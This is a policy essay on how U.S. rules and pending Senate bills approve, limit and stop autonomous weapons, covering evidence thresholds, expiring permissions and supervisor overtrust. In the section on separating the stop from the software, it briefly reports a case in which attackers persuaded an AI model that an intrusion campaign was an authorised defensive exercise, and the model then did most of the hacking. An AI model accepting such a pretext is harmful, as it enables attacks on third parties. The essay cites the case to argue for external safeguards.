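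| Drone that searches a road for enemy vehicles | Yes | No exemption applies |

The word "equipment" protects people less than it might seem to. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, defines a "materiel target" as a military object such as a vehicle, vessel or aircraft, and excludes individuals. On that reading, a fighter jet with a pilot inside is equipment, so a system that shoots at jets can still be exempt.

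Exempt systems go through the ordinary process for buying weapons. Officials must record why a system is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify it in a way the exemption doesn't cover. The ordinary process is therefore the main check on many weapons that shoot down drones over a base. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to speed up the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding such weapons.

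There is a reasonable case for exempting these defences, because they protect people who may have only seconds to respond and navies have decades of experience with them. But most of the wrong engagements that investigators have examined closely involved air defences. The Patriot failures came from misclassified aircraft and poor identification equipment, faults that a second group of reviewers might have questioned.

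### What the officials must verify

The officials consider mostly plans in the first review and mostly evidence in the second.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows people to exercise it | Demonstrations show that they can |
| Limits of time and place | The design keeps engagements within them, or makes the system stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
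| Harm to non-targets | The design and planned use, including the logic for selecting targets, account for the risk | No separate item |
| Failures and interference | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and somebody monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct the software quickly |
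| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are understandable |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For systems that use AI, both reviews also cover the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

The third row matters most for an evidence threshold. The officials must consider the logic for selecting targets while the weapon is still a design, but the list does not require them to reconsider it once there are test results. They could still ask about it then, since the tests must be rigorous enough for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

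The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so the Pentagon doesn't have to eliminate the risk by never attacking. That is sensible, because a defence that never fires is useless. But the directive doesn't specify an acceptable level. In the earlier radar example, firing on two alarms did about ten times as much harm as never firing, so reviewers should at least compare a proposed system with one that never fires.

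An approved system needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The armed service that owns the system is responsible for submitting it for review. The service can ask the working group whether a review is necessary, but it has an interest in deciding that a change is minor.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the approvals. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so a system fielded under a waiver should still have test results and a lawyer's opinion. But without the senior review, perhaps nobody outside the programme would have to consider the two together.

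### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The first question in both reviews is whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

Defenders of the flexible wording can point out that one standard has to cover both a ship with seconds to stop a missile and an officer watching a parked truck. A rule strict enough for the decision to attack the truck would leave the ship undefended. Flexible wording lets reviewers require more human involvement when there is time for it.

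The objection is that almost any weapon could pass review, because programme managers could argue that people exercised judgment when they wrote the target profile or launched the weapon. Reviewers who disagreed would have no definition to rely on, and two honest groups of officials could reach opposite decisions about the same drone.

Proposed replacements have not fully removed the ambiguity. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress to ensure that service members hold "final decision-making authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems". A commander who decides to launch a drone has made a final decision about its use, even if the drone then chooses the target, so a rule meant to require human approval of each target would need to include that requirement explicitly.

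The Senate committee that drafted the 2027 defence act instead listed features that a system must have, which according to the Arms Control Association include human supervision, a way to intervene, manual control as a fallback, and adequate monitoring data. It is easier for a reviewer to check whether a stop control exists than whether judgment is "appropriate". But the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown was formally in control, so a weapon can have every feature on such a list and still give a person no real choice.

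### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 may no longer be current. President Trump issued NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 (EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered yearly reviews of the directive because AI is changing quickly.

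The memorandum did not specify whether to keep the senior review, the exemptions or the phrase about human judgment. The update had to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy. That policy could support a lighter process, since it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and criticizes bureaucracy under earlier presidents. It could also support a stricter one, since it requires AI to be reliable and controllable and calls for rigorous testing.

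Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* discusses a memorandum that places accountability within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. The three-signature review would be compatible with the memorandum, since everyone who signs is a Pentagon official. A certificate from an outside body would be harder to reconcile with it.

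A news search found no report of a new edition, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline or what any update changed. Some of the current rules may not be public, because NSPM-11 ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters within the same 90 days.

Who must approve a system will matter for the U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters the Pentagon is planning. It is meant to bring scattered drone programmes together and to start work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to talk to Congress by the end of December about powers to buy equipment. If Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

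The 2023 directive applies to the whole department, so the new command's weapons would need the same approvals. But the directive requires only the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for review. An updated edition should add the new command to that list. Outside approval matters more if the same headquarters both buys drones and has strong reasons to deploy them quickly.

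### Two bills with different reviewers

In June 2026 two Democratic senators proposed putting approval rules into law. Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 4 June, and Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 8 June.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Kelly, S. 4682 | Schiff, S. 4697 |
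|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials | The director of operational test and evaluation | The same officials as in the directive |
| When | Before development and before fielding | Before fielding | Before development and before fielding |
| Supervised defences | Mostly exempt | Apparently outside the certification rule | Exempt, except in some populated areas |
| After a change | New review if the system differs "substantially" | New tests after a significant software update or change of surroundings | New review if the system differs "materially" |
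| Waiver of the approval | Deputy secretary may grant one | None | None |

Kelly would give the decision to the director who oversees operational testing. An autonomous weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision could not enter service until the director certified that it allows for "ultimate human responsibility" and meets the Pentagon's reliability standards. Before certification, an independent team would try to defeat the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, false signals and broken communications.

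This has a clear advantage over the directive because the test director does not run weapons programmes and is well placed to understand a calibration table. The adversarial test would also cover deliberate deception, which ordinary trials do not measure well. The director would have to publish testing standards within 18 months, so outsiders could judge whether they were demanding enough.

But Kelly's certificate would come late, when a weapon is ready for fielding. By then the Pentagon may have spent years and a great deal of money on it, and refusing approval is much harder than changing a design. The director's office also has less capacity for oversight because of the 2025 staff cuts. And the bill defines human responsibility partly by what is "appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that a weapon built to work without a radio link doesn't need a way for people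 to intervene. That would bring back the ambiguity the bill was meant to remove.

The certificate would also not apply to many air defences, because a supervised system like Patriot does not operate "without human supervision", unless officials read the rule as covering any weapon that could keep firing if its operator walked away.

Schiff's bill would instead turn most of the directive's review into law, with some important changes in wording. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if its makers don't intend it to act autonomously in any mode, while the bill would exempt it only if it can't act autonomously. Under the bill, the Altius drone's reported ability to attack by itself would be enough to require a review, even if an operator always made the final decision.

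Schiff would require a new review whenever any of five kinds of change makes a material difference to the system. The directive already lists the same five, but it requires a new review only if the difference also takes the system outside its earlier approval. That gives officials more discretion to decide that no new review is needed.

The larger change concerns defences in towns. A supervised gun protecting a barracks from rockets is exempt today, even in the middle of a city. Schiff's bill would remove the exemption if the area the gun can fire into included dense population or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would have to certify that the gun can "effectively distinguish" military targets from civilians and civilian objects in heavily cluttered surroundings.

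Another clause in the bill would exempt some systems from these approval rules. A system would be exempt if it is used only against incoming munitions, there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot, and no death or serious injury is reasonably foreseeable. The barracks gun might qualify, but over a city, falling debris or a passing airliner could make injuries foreseeable, so lawyers could argue either way. The clause also lists "unmanned aircraft systems" in a way that could be read as exempting some armed drones, though the drafters probably meant to exempt defences against drones.

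Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, would cover more air defences than either of these because it includes operator-supervised systems. It would require written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman. That official would have to ensure that the department had documented the system's known limitations, ways of failing and assumptions. Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice before the first use of each category of system.

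### What happened to the Senate rules

These proposals had their best chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's rules on autonomous weapons largely followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and included substantial parts of Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) also report that Kelly's provision entered the bill, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

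The committee would have written the directive's existing review into law and added testing criteria. The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but only Congress can repeal a statute, so the law would have protected the review from an update like the one NSPM-11 ordered. A statute is also harder to correct, however. If Congress wrote the present exemptions into law, the Pentagon might have more trouble responding when a supervised defence turned out to be riskier than expected.

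The draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, which may help explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9, and that the House version separately required updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons.

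The bill then stalled in the full Senate. On 14 July, a vote to end debate on taking it up failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed (U.S. Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

The final House text is dated 8 December 2026. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that at least one of the committee's testing provisions, a change to the alternative test pathway for certain programmes, survived under the same heading. Other headings cover standards for autonomous weapons against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, and deputy directors for the operational test office. The last heading also covers the availability of the office's annual reports, which had disappeared from its website by July.

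None of the headings on procurement, research and testing matches the committee's review of autonomous weapons, but negotiators may not have dropped it. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) did not place the review among its procurement and research provisions either, so it could appear in a later part of the House text. It is therefore unclear whether the codified review, Kelly's language on human responsibility or any certification requirement survived.

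### The British approach

As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must carry out the legal review that Article 36 requires. Each state may choose who carries out the review and how senior they must be, so the treaty guarantees a legal opinion but does not require three senior officials to approve the system.

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI also requires human involvement, suited to the context, in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The wording is about as flexible as the American phrase, but because the policy counts setting limits as a form of human control, a British reviewer has good reason to ask what the limits are and whether they work.

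### Whether anyone examines the evidence threshold

None of the American processes clearly requires a reviewer to look at the confidence score a target must reach before a weapon may fire. Suppose a company submits two versions of a drone with the same search area, time limit, controls, training course and stop button. One attacks when a target is at least 91% likely to be hostile, and the other attacks only at 99.9% or above. The directive's list does not require officials to compare the two figures, although the first version would wrongly attack far more targets.

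The directive comes closest in its question about whether the logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets. An official who took that question seriously would want to know the threshold, but it arises before development, when nobody can yet measure the weapon's calibration. The directive also mentions "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" as part of the research priorities that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees, but no reviewer has to confirm that a particular weapon meets one.

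Schiff's test for defences in populated areas would be harder to pass without good evidence, because officials could hardly certify that a gun distinguishes airliners from missiles without seeing its error rates. The bill sets no limit on those rates, and the test would not apply to a drone that hunts vehicles in open country. Kelly's adversarial test could reveal that an enemy can push a harmless object's score above the threshold, but not necessarily whether the threshold is right for ordinary traffic. Gillibrand's requirement to document assumptions might reveal what proportion of tracks was assumed to be hostile.

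The directive leaves an even bigger gap when the threshold changes after approval. If commanders can lower it through a setting, they may do so without changing the algorithm, the mission, the surroundings or the type of target. An armed service could then reasonably conclude that the directive does not require a new review, even though the weapon would now fire on evidence that the approving officials never considered.

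The Pentagon could fix this without a new law. The next edition of the directive could require the officials to approve the lowest permitted threshold for each type of target, after seeing how often the system is right at that threshold and the ratio of harms on which it is based. Lowering the threshold further would then require a new review. The same rule could apply to exempt defences, with a less senior official approving the threshold. Someone outside the programme would then have to consider what level of confidence a new air defence system needs to fire before the system could be issued to troops.

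## Withdrawing the permission and shutting the system down

A sensor can fail in a second, possibly months after officials approved the firing threshold. Software can withdraw a weapon's permission to attack when the evidence deteriorates, if somebody has decided beforehand what counts as failure and how the weapon regains permission. People also need ways to withdraw it, because they may know things the sensors can't show, such as a new ceasefire or refugees on a nearby road.

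### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

In the Modern War Institute essay on electronic warfare, Oktenli proposes that software withdraw a permission as soon as any required piece of evidence fails, but restore it only after a deliberate check. The check might require the evidence to stay good for some time, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these.

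Oktenli describes a loitering munition that loses its radio link and reliable satellite positioning while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. The munition correctly loses its permission to attack. Then one reading improves, for example when the link briefly returns or a target's track steadies for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission as soon as that one reading crosses its threshold, even though the other evidence may still be poor.

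Suppose a weapon may attack only when its confidence is at least 0.99, and it has already lost this permission because of interference. It then takes one reading a second.

| Second | Confidence | Permission under a single threshold | Good seconds in a row | Permission if five in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | On | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 0.97 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 3 | 0.992 | On | 1 | Off |
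| 4 | 0.96 | Off | 0 | Off |
| 5 | 0.993 | On | 1 | Off |

With a single threshold, permission changes at every reading, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". The weapon could fire in three of the five seconds, although the readings average only 0.982. One high reading is enough to let it fire, and the highest of several noisy readings is usually above the true value. If permission requires five good seconds in a row, it stays off for all five seconds. It could return in the ninth second at the earliest, if the next four readings are all good.

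Engineers call this built-in resistance to switching back hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid switching every few seconds. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies the same idea to autonomous software agents, which reverse a decision only if doing so improves the result by a set minimum. The book relies on work from 1999 by Hespanha and Morse showing that a system that switches between stable modes remains stable if it stays in each one long enough on average. The weapon's permission might end when a reading falls below 0.99 and return only when one rises above 0.997, which none of the five readings does.

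The theory supports a delay, but a weapon that switches modes smoothly can still attack the wrong thing. Requiring a minimum stay in every mode would be dangerous, because the weapon would keep its permission for a while after the evidence had failed. Oktenli avoids this by delaying only the recovery of permission.

Oktenli doesn't propose a figure for the delay, but a simple calculation shows that a few more seconds of waiting can make a false recovery much rarer. Suppose that during interference each second's reading has an independent 60% chance of passing by luck. A run of five passes then takes about 30 seconds to appear on average, so the weapon would soon regain permission without any real improvement. A run of ten takes nearly 7 minutes. If the sensor has recovered and 99% of its readings pass, the weapon waits about 5 seconds under the shorter rule and 11 under the longer one.

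This is too optimistic if an enemy is causing the interference, because the enemy can pause it, and good readings during a pause don't come by chance. In that case, confirmation from a sensor that the interference doesn't affect is more useful than a longer wait.

The delay also reduces the time left to respond to an attack. A ship's officer may have only 9 seconds to respond to a fast missile, and a five-second recovery would take more than half of that time. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians, and proposes that the requirements specify how to set the rule instead of giving one number for every weapon.

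Testers normally check whether jamming or decoys fool the classifier. Oktenli also wants them to plot the weapon's permissions during the attack, to show whether permission ended when it should have, came back too early, or switched on and off under pulsed interference. A classifier could pass the usual test with a good average even if its score crossed the threshold dozens of times.

### Whether an enemy could jam a weapon into inaction

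If a weapon loses permission when its evidence deteriorates, the enemy has a reason to degrade that evidence. By jamming continuously, the enemy might create an area where the weapon never attacks. Oktenli replies that enemies already attack sensors, navigation and communications, and that leaving a weapon with full permission wouldn't defeat the jamming. It would only let the weapon attack on uncertain evidence.

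Oktenli would instead have planners decide before the mission what the weapon may still do when its evidence is poor, such as follow a track or fly home. It could attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

Oktenli is right that jamming doesn't make a doubtful target any less doubtful. But under this rule, jamming can still protect enemy vehicles. An army that follows the rule will sometimes know that enemy vehicles are nearby and be unable to use these weapons against them. It would have to send a different weapon, find the jammer, or accept the loss.

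Slow recovery stops one clean moment from restoring permission, but it also makes brief interference more effective at keeping a weapon inactive. If a single bad second resets the count to zero, an occasional burst of jamming is enough to keep permission off. Oktenli warns that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, and that an enemy could use it to influence when a weapon may act. Designers could reduce this problem by requiring, say, nine good seconds out of ten, though the system would then tolerate one bad reading.

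Erring towards inaction is usually right for a drone looking for trucks, but it is much harder to accept for a ship, where inaction could kill the crew. A ship's defence therefore needs a fallback that works when automatic fire is off, such as a second type of sensor or an officer who can fire manually. The software should also withdraw permission in response to the loss of evidence, not the jamming itself. If an infrared camera keeps the probability of a real missile above the threshold while the radar is jammed, there is no reason to withdraw permission.

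### Five ways for people to stop a weapon

There are at least five ways to stop a weapon, and they work at different times.

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it must work | What it cannot undo | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire: no new engagements | The commander | Before the next shot | Shots already fired | The order doesn't reach every weapon, or nobody lifts it in time for a real attack |
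| Veto: stop one announced engagement | The supervising operator | Within the veto window, which may be a few seconds | Anything after firing | The operator doesn't notice the mistake or trusts the machine |
| Abort after launch | An operator with a link to the munition | Early enough for it to turn away or destroy itself | The launch, and any damage from debris | The link fails, or there is no safe place for the munition to go |
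| Expiring permission | The commander who grants and renews it | At a set time, without a new message | Attacks before the expiry | Renewal becomes a habit, or jamming blocks a renewal the unit needs |
| Full shutdown | An operator on site or the commander | Before the fault causes more harm | Earlier harm, and the loss of protection during a restart | It leaves people undefended, or leaves a live munition on the ground |

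A hold-fire order keeps the sensors running, so a ship's crew can continue tracking an aircraft and lift the order if the aircraft turns out to be hostile. A full shutdown makes sense when the crew no longer trusts the system, for instance because the screen shows missiles that don't exist. The crew must then restart and check the system before it can defend them again. A crew with only a shutdown control might hesitate to use it during an attack, which is a good reason to provide a hold-fire control as well.

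A veto works only if somebody acts, so the weapon fires if the operator is looking elsewhere. If the system requires approval instead, it does not attack unless the operator responds. In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli similarly proposes that autonomous systems pause for a limited time before high-stakes actions and abort if they have not received authorisation by the end. This is a sensible default for a strike near a civilian power station, but a ship that used it against missiles would be defenceless whenever its operator was distracted.

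An operator who decides to abort an attack after launch has less time to act than the munition's remaining flight time. Suppose a munition begins its dive 500 metres from a truck at 50 metres per second and would hit it in 10 seconds. If the picture takes 1 second to reach the operator, the abort order takes 1 second to return, and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn clear, the operator has 5 seconds to notice a mistake and act. A faster munition would leave less time. Planners also need to choose beforehand where an aborted munition should go, since its path away from the target might cross a crowded road.

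Of the five methods, only permission that expires unless a commander renews it can stop a weapon nobody can reach. Suppose each renewal gives a drone 10 minutes of permission, and the link fails just after a renewal. If the commander learns 2 minutes later that refugees have entered the area, the drone has permission to attack for another 8 minutes. If each renewal lasted 1 minute, the permission would already have expired.

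However, shorter permissions also make it easier for an enemy to stop the drone from attacking. The enemy must block renewals for up to 10 minutes if the permission lasts 10 minutes, but for only 1 minute if it lasts 1 minute. The period a commander chooses therefore limits how long the drone can attack without contact and determines roughly how long the enemy must jam it. A commander might reasonably choose a long period in an empty desert and a very short one near a town, where more can change in 10 minutes.

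Expiry also works badly if software renews the permission whenever it has a link, because the renewal then shows only that the link works. A commander who renews it personally every minute will soon press the button without thinking. Renewal would mean more if it required one specific check, such as whether a recent image of the area shows civilian traffic.

The manufacturer could hold a sixth power, remote shutdown, but American policy now restricts it. In NSPM-11, the White House told the national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that troops depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This protects a unit from losing its defences because of a commercial dispute. It also means that an engineer who finds a dangerous fault cannot switch off every affected weapon without that approval. The government would need an official who could receive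 the warning at any hour and had the authority to order a shutdown.

### Keeping the stop separate from the software it stops

A stopping mechanism is least useful when it depends on the component that has failed. Suppose a drone must break off its attack whenever its classifier detects a school bus. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a military truck, the same error will cause the drone to target the bus and prevent the abort from triggering.

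Oktenli's essay on authority makes this argument with an example from cyberwarfare. In November 2025 an AI developer disclosed that state-linked attackers had tricked its model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into the systems of roughly 30 organisations. Its own restraint failed because the attackers could influence what it treated as permitted. An enemy can't persuade a target classifier in conversation, but can still change the sensor data that reaches it.

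Oktenli would therefore enforce permission outside the AI model, at the point where a decision becomes an action, and preferably with a hardware component that the AI does not control. The classifier could still recommend an attack, but the weapon would not fire unless a separate mechanism first confirmed that the permission was still valid. This mechanism could work without access to the classifier's internals, which would help a military unit that had bought software it couldn't inspect.

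Such a mechanism can most easily enforce conditions that don't depend on recognising the target. A clock can show that permission has expired, and a physical switch can show that the operator has ordered the weapon to hold fire. A position check can keep the weapon inside a boundary if its navigation works.

Separation doesn't fix a wrong confidence score. If the classifier gives 99.9% confidence that a bus is a military target, the separate mechanism can confirm that the score is above the threshold, but it can't detect the error without information from another source. The Patriot shootdowns in Iraq showed the danger of relying on a classification to limit a weapon when that classification is wrong.

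The separate mechanism can also break. If a fault allows firing, the safeguard is gone without anyone noticing, so crews should test it regularly. If a fault prevents firing, a ship could lose its defence during an attack. Designers can't make both kinds of failure harmless, so they should choose between them using the same ratio of harms that sets the evidence threshold. For a drone that hunts vehicles, this usually favours a mechanism that blocks firing when it fails. For a ship's last defence, it favours a backup that the crew can operate directly.

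Oktenli also points out that checking one action at a time can miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together lead to serious harm. A drone might make a series of small, permitted changes to its search area and end up over a town that the commander never considered. The separate mechanism should therefore compare each move with the limits of the whole mission, not only with the drone's previous position.

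### What a weapon may do after losing its link

Governments have changed their rules on lost communications, and the current American rule is looser than the old one. In its 2012 directive, the U.S. Department of Defense prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that had lost communications from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. This kept jamming from turning a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one.

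The replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), has no such sentence. It still requires a weapon to end an engagement or request an operator's input when it can't finish within its limits on time, area and other conditions. But losing the link doesn't by itself take a weapon outside those limits. A drone approved to search a given road for an hour could lose contact after 12 minutes and still be within its limits.

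Senator Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, would restore and extend the old rule. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are uncrewed platforms or part of one. If communications were degraded or lost, these weapons could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. For example, a drone could finish an attack on a bridge that a person had chosen, but it couldn't attack a truck it had just found.

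The clause doesn't define "degraded", so it is unclear whether a drone would lose its permission whenever its video became slow or only when commands stopped arriving. The clause also lists "general classes or specific types of targets" among the things an operator must have selected, so a manufacturer might argue that an operator who chose "enemy tanks" before launch had selected the whole class. The better reading is probably that each tank is still an individual target that nobody selected, since otherwise the clause would permit most of what it appears to forbid. Congress could settle this by requiring the operator to select the particular target.

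The clause has no exception for self-defence. If an uncrewed boat with an automatic gun lost its link, it could be unable to shoot at a drone diving on it, unless lawyers found an exemption elsewhere in the bill. Losing the boat may be acceptable because nobody is aboard, but if it is protecting a crewed ship, being unable to shoot is much worse because it endangers the ship's crew.

Others want approved missions to continue after contact is lost, so that the enemy can't protect itself by jamming. Oktenli mentions a 2025 Modern War Institute article arguing that uncrewed systems will need a version of commander's intent to do useful work without contact. Another analysis from the same institute calls for encoded boundaries, abort rules and conditions for waiting, rerouting or attacking.

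Ukraine's experience shows why armies want drones that can operate without a live link to a person, and how little outsiders can confirm about their use. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that drones there fairly commonly operate without a constant link. It also describes a test in which, according to the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, drones had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The government has not confirmed this, and officially Ukraine doesn't field systems that can select and engage targets without human involvement. The common use of drones without a constant link is not evidence that they typically select their own targets, because a drone can finish an attack without a link after a person has chosen the target.

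Both sides would let a weapon fly home or finish an attack on a target that a person had selected, but they disagree about new targets. Permission that expires would be a compromise, though neither the bill nor the 2023 directive contains it. A commander could allow a drone to look for new targets for 5 minutes after losing its link, in an area that people had just examined and found empty of civilians. After that, it could finish only an attack on a target a person had chosen. The enemy would not be safe as soon as the link failed, and the time limit would restrict how much the situation could change unseen. This would still break Schiff's rule, and it would be a poor choice for a road near a town, where a bus could arrive within 5 minutes.

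### The stopping clauses in the Senate bills

Senator Kelly's bill, S. 4682, deals with stopping a weapon more directly than Schiff's does, but it qualifies almost everything. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, it would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons during a mission and intervene or end the use of force. The weapons would also need a fallback to manual control under jamming, false signals or other attack. Each of these three requirements applies only "when appropriate given system design", and the whole list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

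| Situation | Kelly, S. 4682 | Schiff, S. 4697 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wants to stop the weapon | Mechanisms to intervene or terminate, when appropriate given the design | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all weapon functions |
| Communications are degraded or jammed | Manual control as a fallback, when appropriate given the design | No engagement of unselected targets by uncrewed systems |
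| The weapon can't stay within its limits | No specific rule | It stops until the operator and commander have evaluated the problem |
| The operator needs to understand what is happening | Information on the weapon's status and decision logic | Timely feedback, including on the quality and sufficiency of the data |

Kelly's qualifier has a legitimate purpose. No one can recall a fired shell, and an operator can't usefully supervise a system that destroys an incoming rocket within milliseconds. Without some flexibility, the bill might outlaw defences that protect vehicle crews. But a separate clause already exempts systems that intercept incoming threats, provided human supervision remains part of their operation. The qualifier therefore matters most for other weapons, including drones that hunt for targets.

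For those drones, a manufacturer could use the qualifier to excuse leaving out a radio receiver. It should be excused only if it could not reasonably have included a way to stop the drone. A better clause would require any manufacturer that leaves out a way to stop its weapon to explain why and to show what replaces it, such as a permission that expires after a short time. The test director who certifies the weapon could then reject a weak explanation.

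Jamming can make manual control impossible, however the rules are worded. An operator on a ship can take over a gun by hand, but an operator 20 kilometres from a drone needs the link that the enemy is jamming. A remote weapon must therefore already have its fallback on board, for example a rule that makes it hold fire and return.

Schiff's requirements don't have Kelly's qualifier, but "clear procedures" for disabling a drone may still fail, for example when the drone is out of radio range. The bill would be stronger if it required a demonstration that the procedure works within a stated time, including after a partial failure.

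Its rule on restarting is more demanding. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within its limits, the operator and commander must assess what was deficient and recommend changes before preparations for an attack begin again. This resembles Oktenli's slow recovery, except that people carry it out. The rule would suit a drone that had drifted outside its search area, but the assessment could take far too long for a ship's gun during a missile attack.

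### Whether supervisors notice mistakes and act in time

All these powers to stop the system, except automatic expiry, depend on a person noticing a problem. Experiments on how people use machine advice give mixed evidence on whether people will notice.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people in a simulated drone operation. In each of the first experiment's 12 trials, the 135 participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it had shown. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

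The robot's opinion was random. Participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time when it agreed with them and changed their answer 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the advice but fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, hardly better than guessing. In 61.9% of the cases where it disagreed, their decision to fire or withdraw went against their first identification. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people again changed their answers in most cases where the robot disagreed.

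The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong and that the final decision was theirs, but some still changed their answers when it disagreed. Their initial confidence averaged about 49%, compared with 66% for those who kept their answers. People were more likely to give way when they were unsure, which is also when a supervisor's second opinion would matter most.

The experiment doesn't show that an air defence crew would make the same mistakes. The task was mainly a test of memory, and Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend it to reproduce military targeting. Participants never learned whether an answer was right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless, but military supervisors also often lack quick feedback. The experiment suggests that a longer veto window may not help supervisors who lack the information to judge the machine's decision. Participants could look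 at the final image for as long as they liked, but this didn't protect them because the image contained nothing that would settle the question.

Military training may help people judge how far to rely on an algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to rely on the algorithm too much or too little.

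This is encouraging, but the cadets were answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not supervising a weapon at the end of a night shift. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed it for a tiny amount of course credit, so they may have been unusually interested. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish that training caused the difference. Still, it suggests that an armed force shouldn't assume its operators will behave like Holbrook's participants.

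Accurate machines can be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a weapon make 1,000 correct decisions has little reason to examine the next one closely. Supervisors also get less practice at stopping a weapon that performs well in ordinary use.

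One answer is to plant deliberate mistakes in practice exercises. An older experiment on command and control, *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, shows how. Participants chose targets in 50 trials without help and 50 with advice that was always correct. In the next 200 trials, the advice was wrong 40 times, and participants knew only that it was highly but not perfectly reliable. The researchers could then study how people handled bad advice after they had learned to trust it. A military exercise could hide false targets among real ones in the same way, but the mistakes would have to be much rarer to match an accurate weapon's error rate.

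None of these three experiments measured how quickly a supervisor can stop an attack that a machine has already announced. Evidence on timing comes mostly from studies of other tasks, such as the driving studies behind the five-second proposal. To support an upper limit, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites combat identification research in which delays of about 10 seconds in position updates made identification much less effective. That finding is about old data, so it supports giving supervisors a current picture throughout the window but doesn't show that 10 seconds of thinking is too long.

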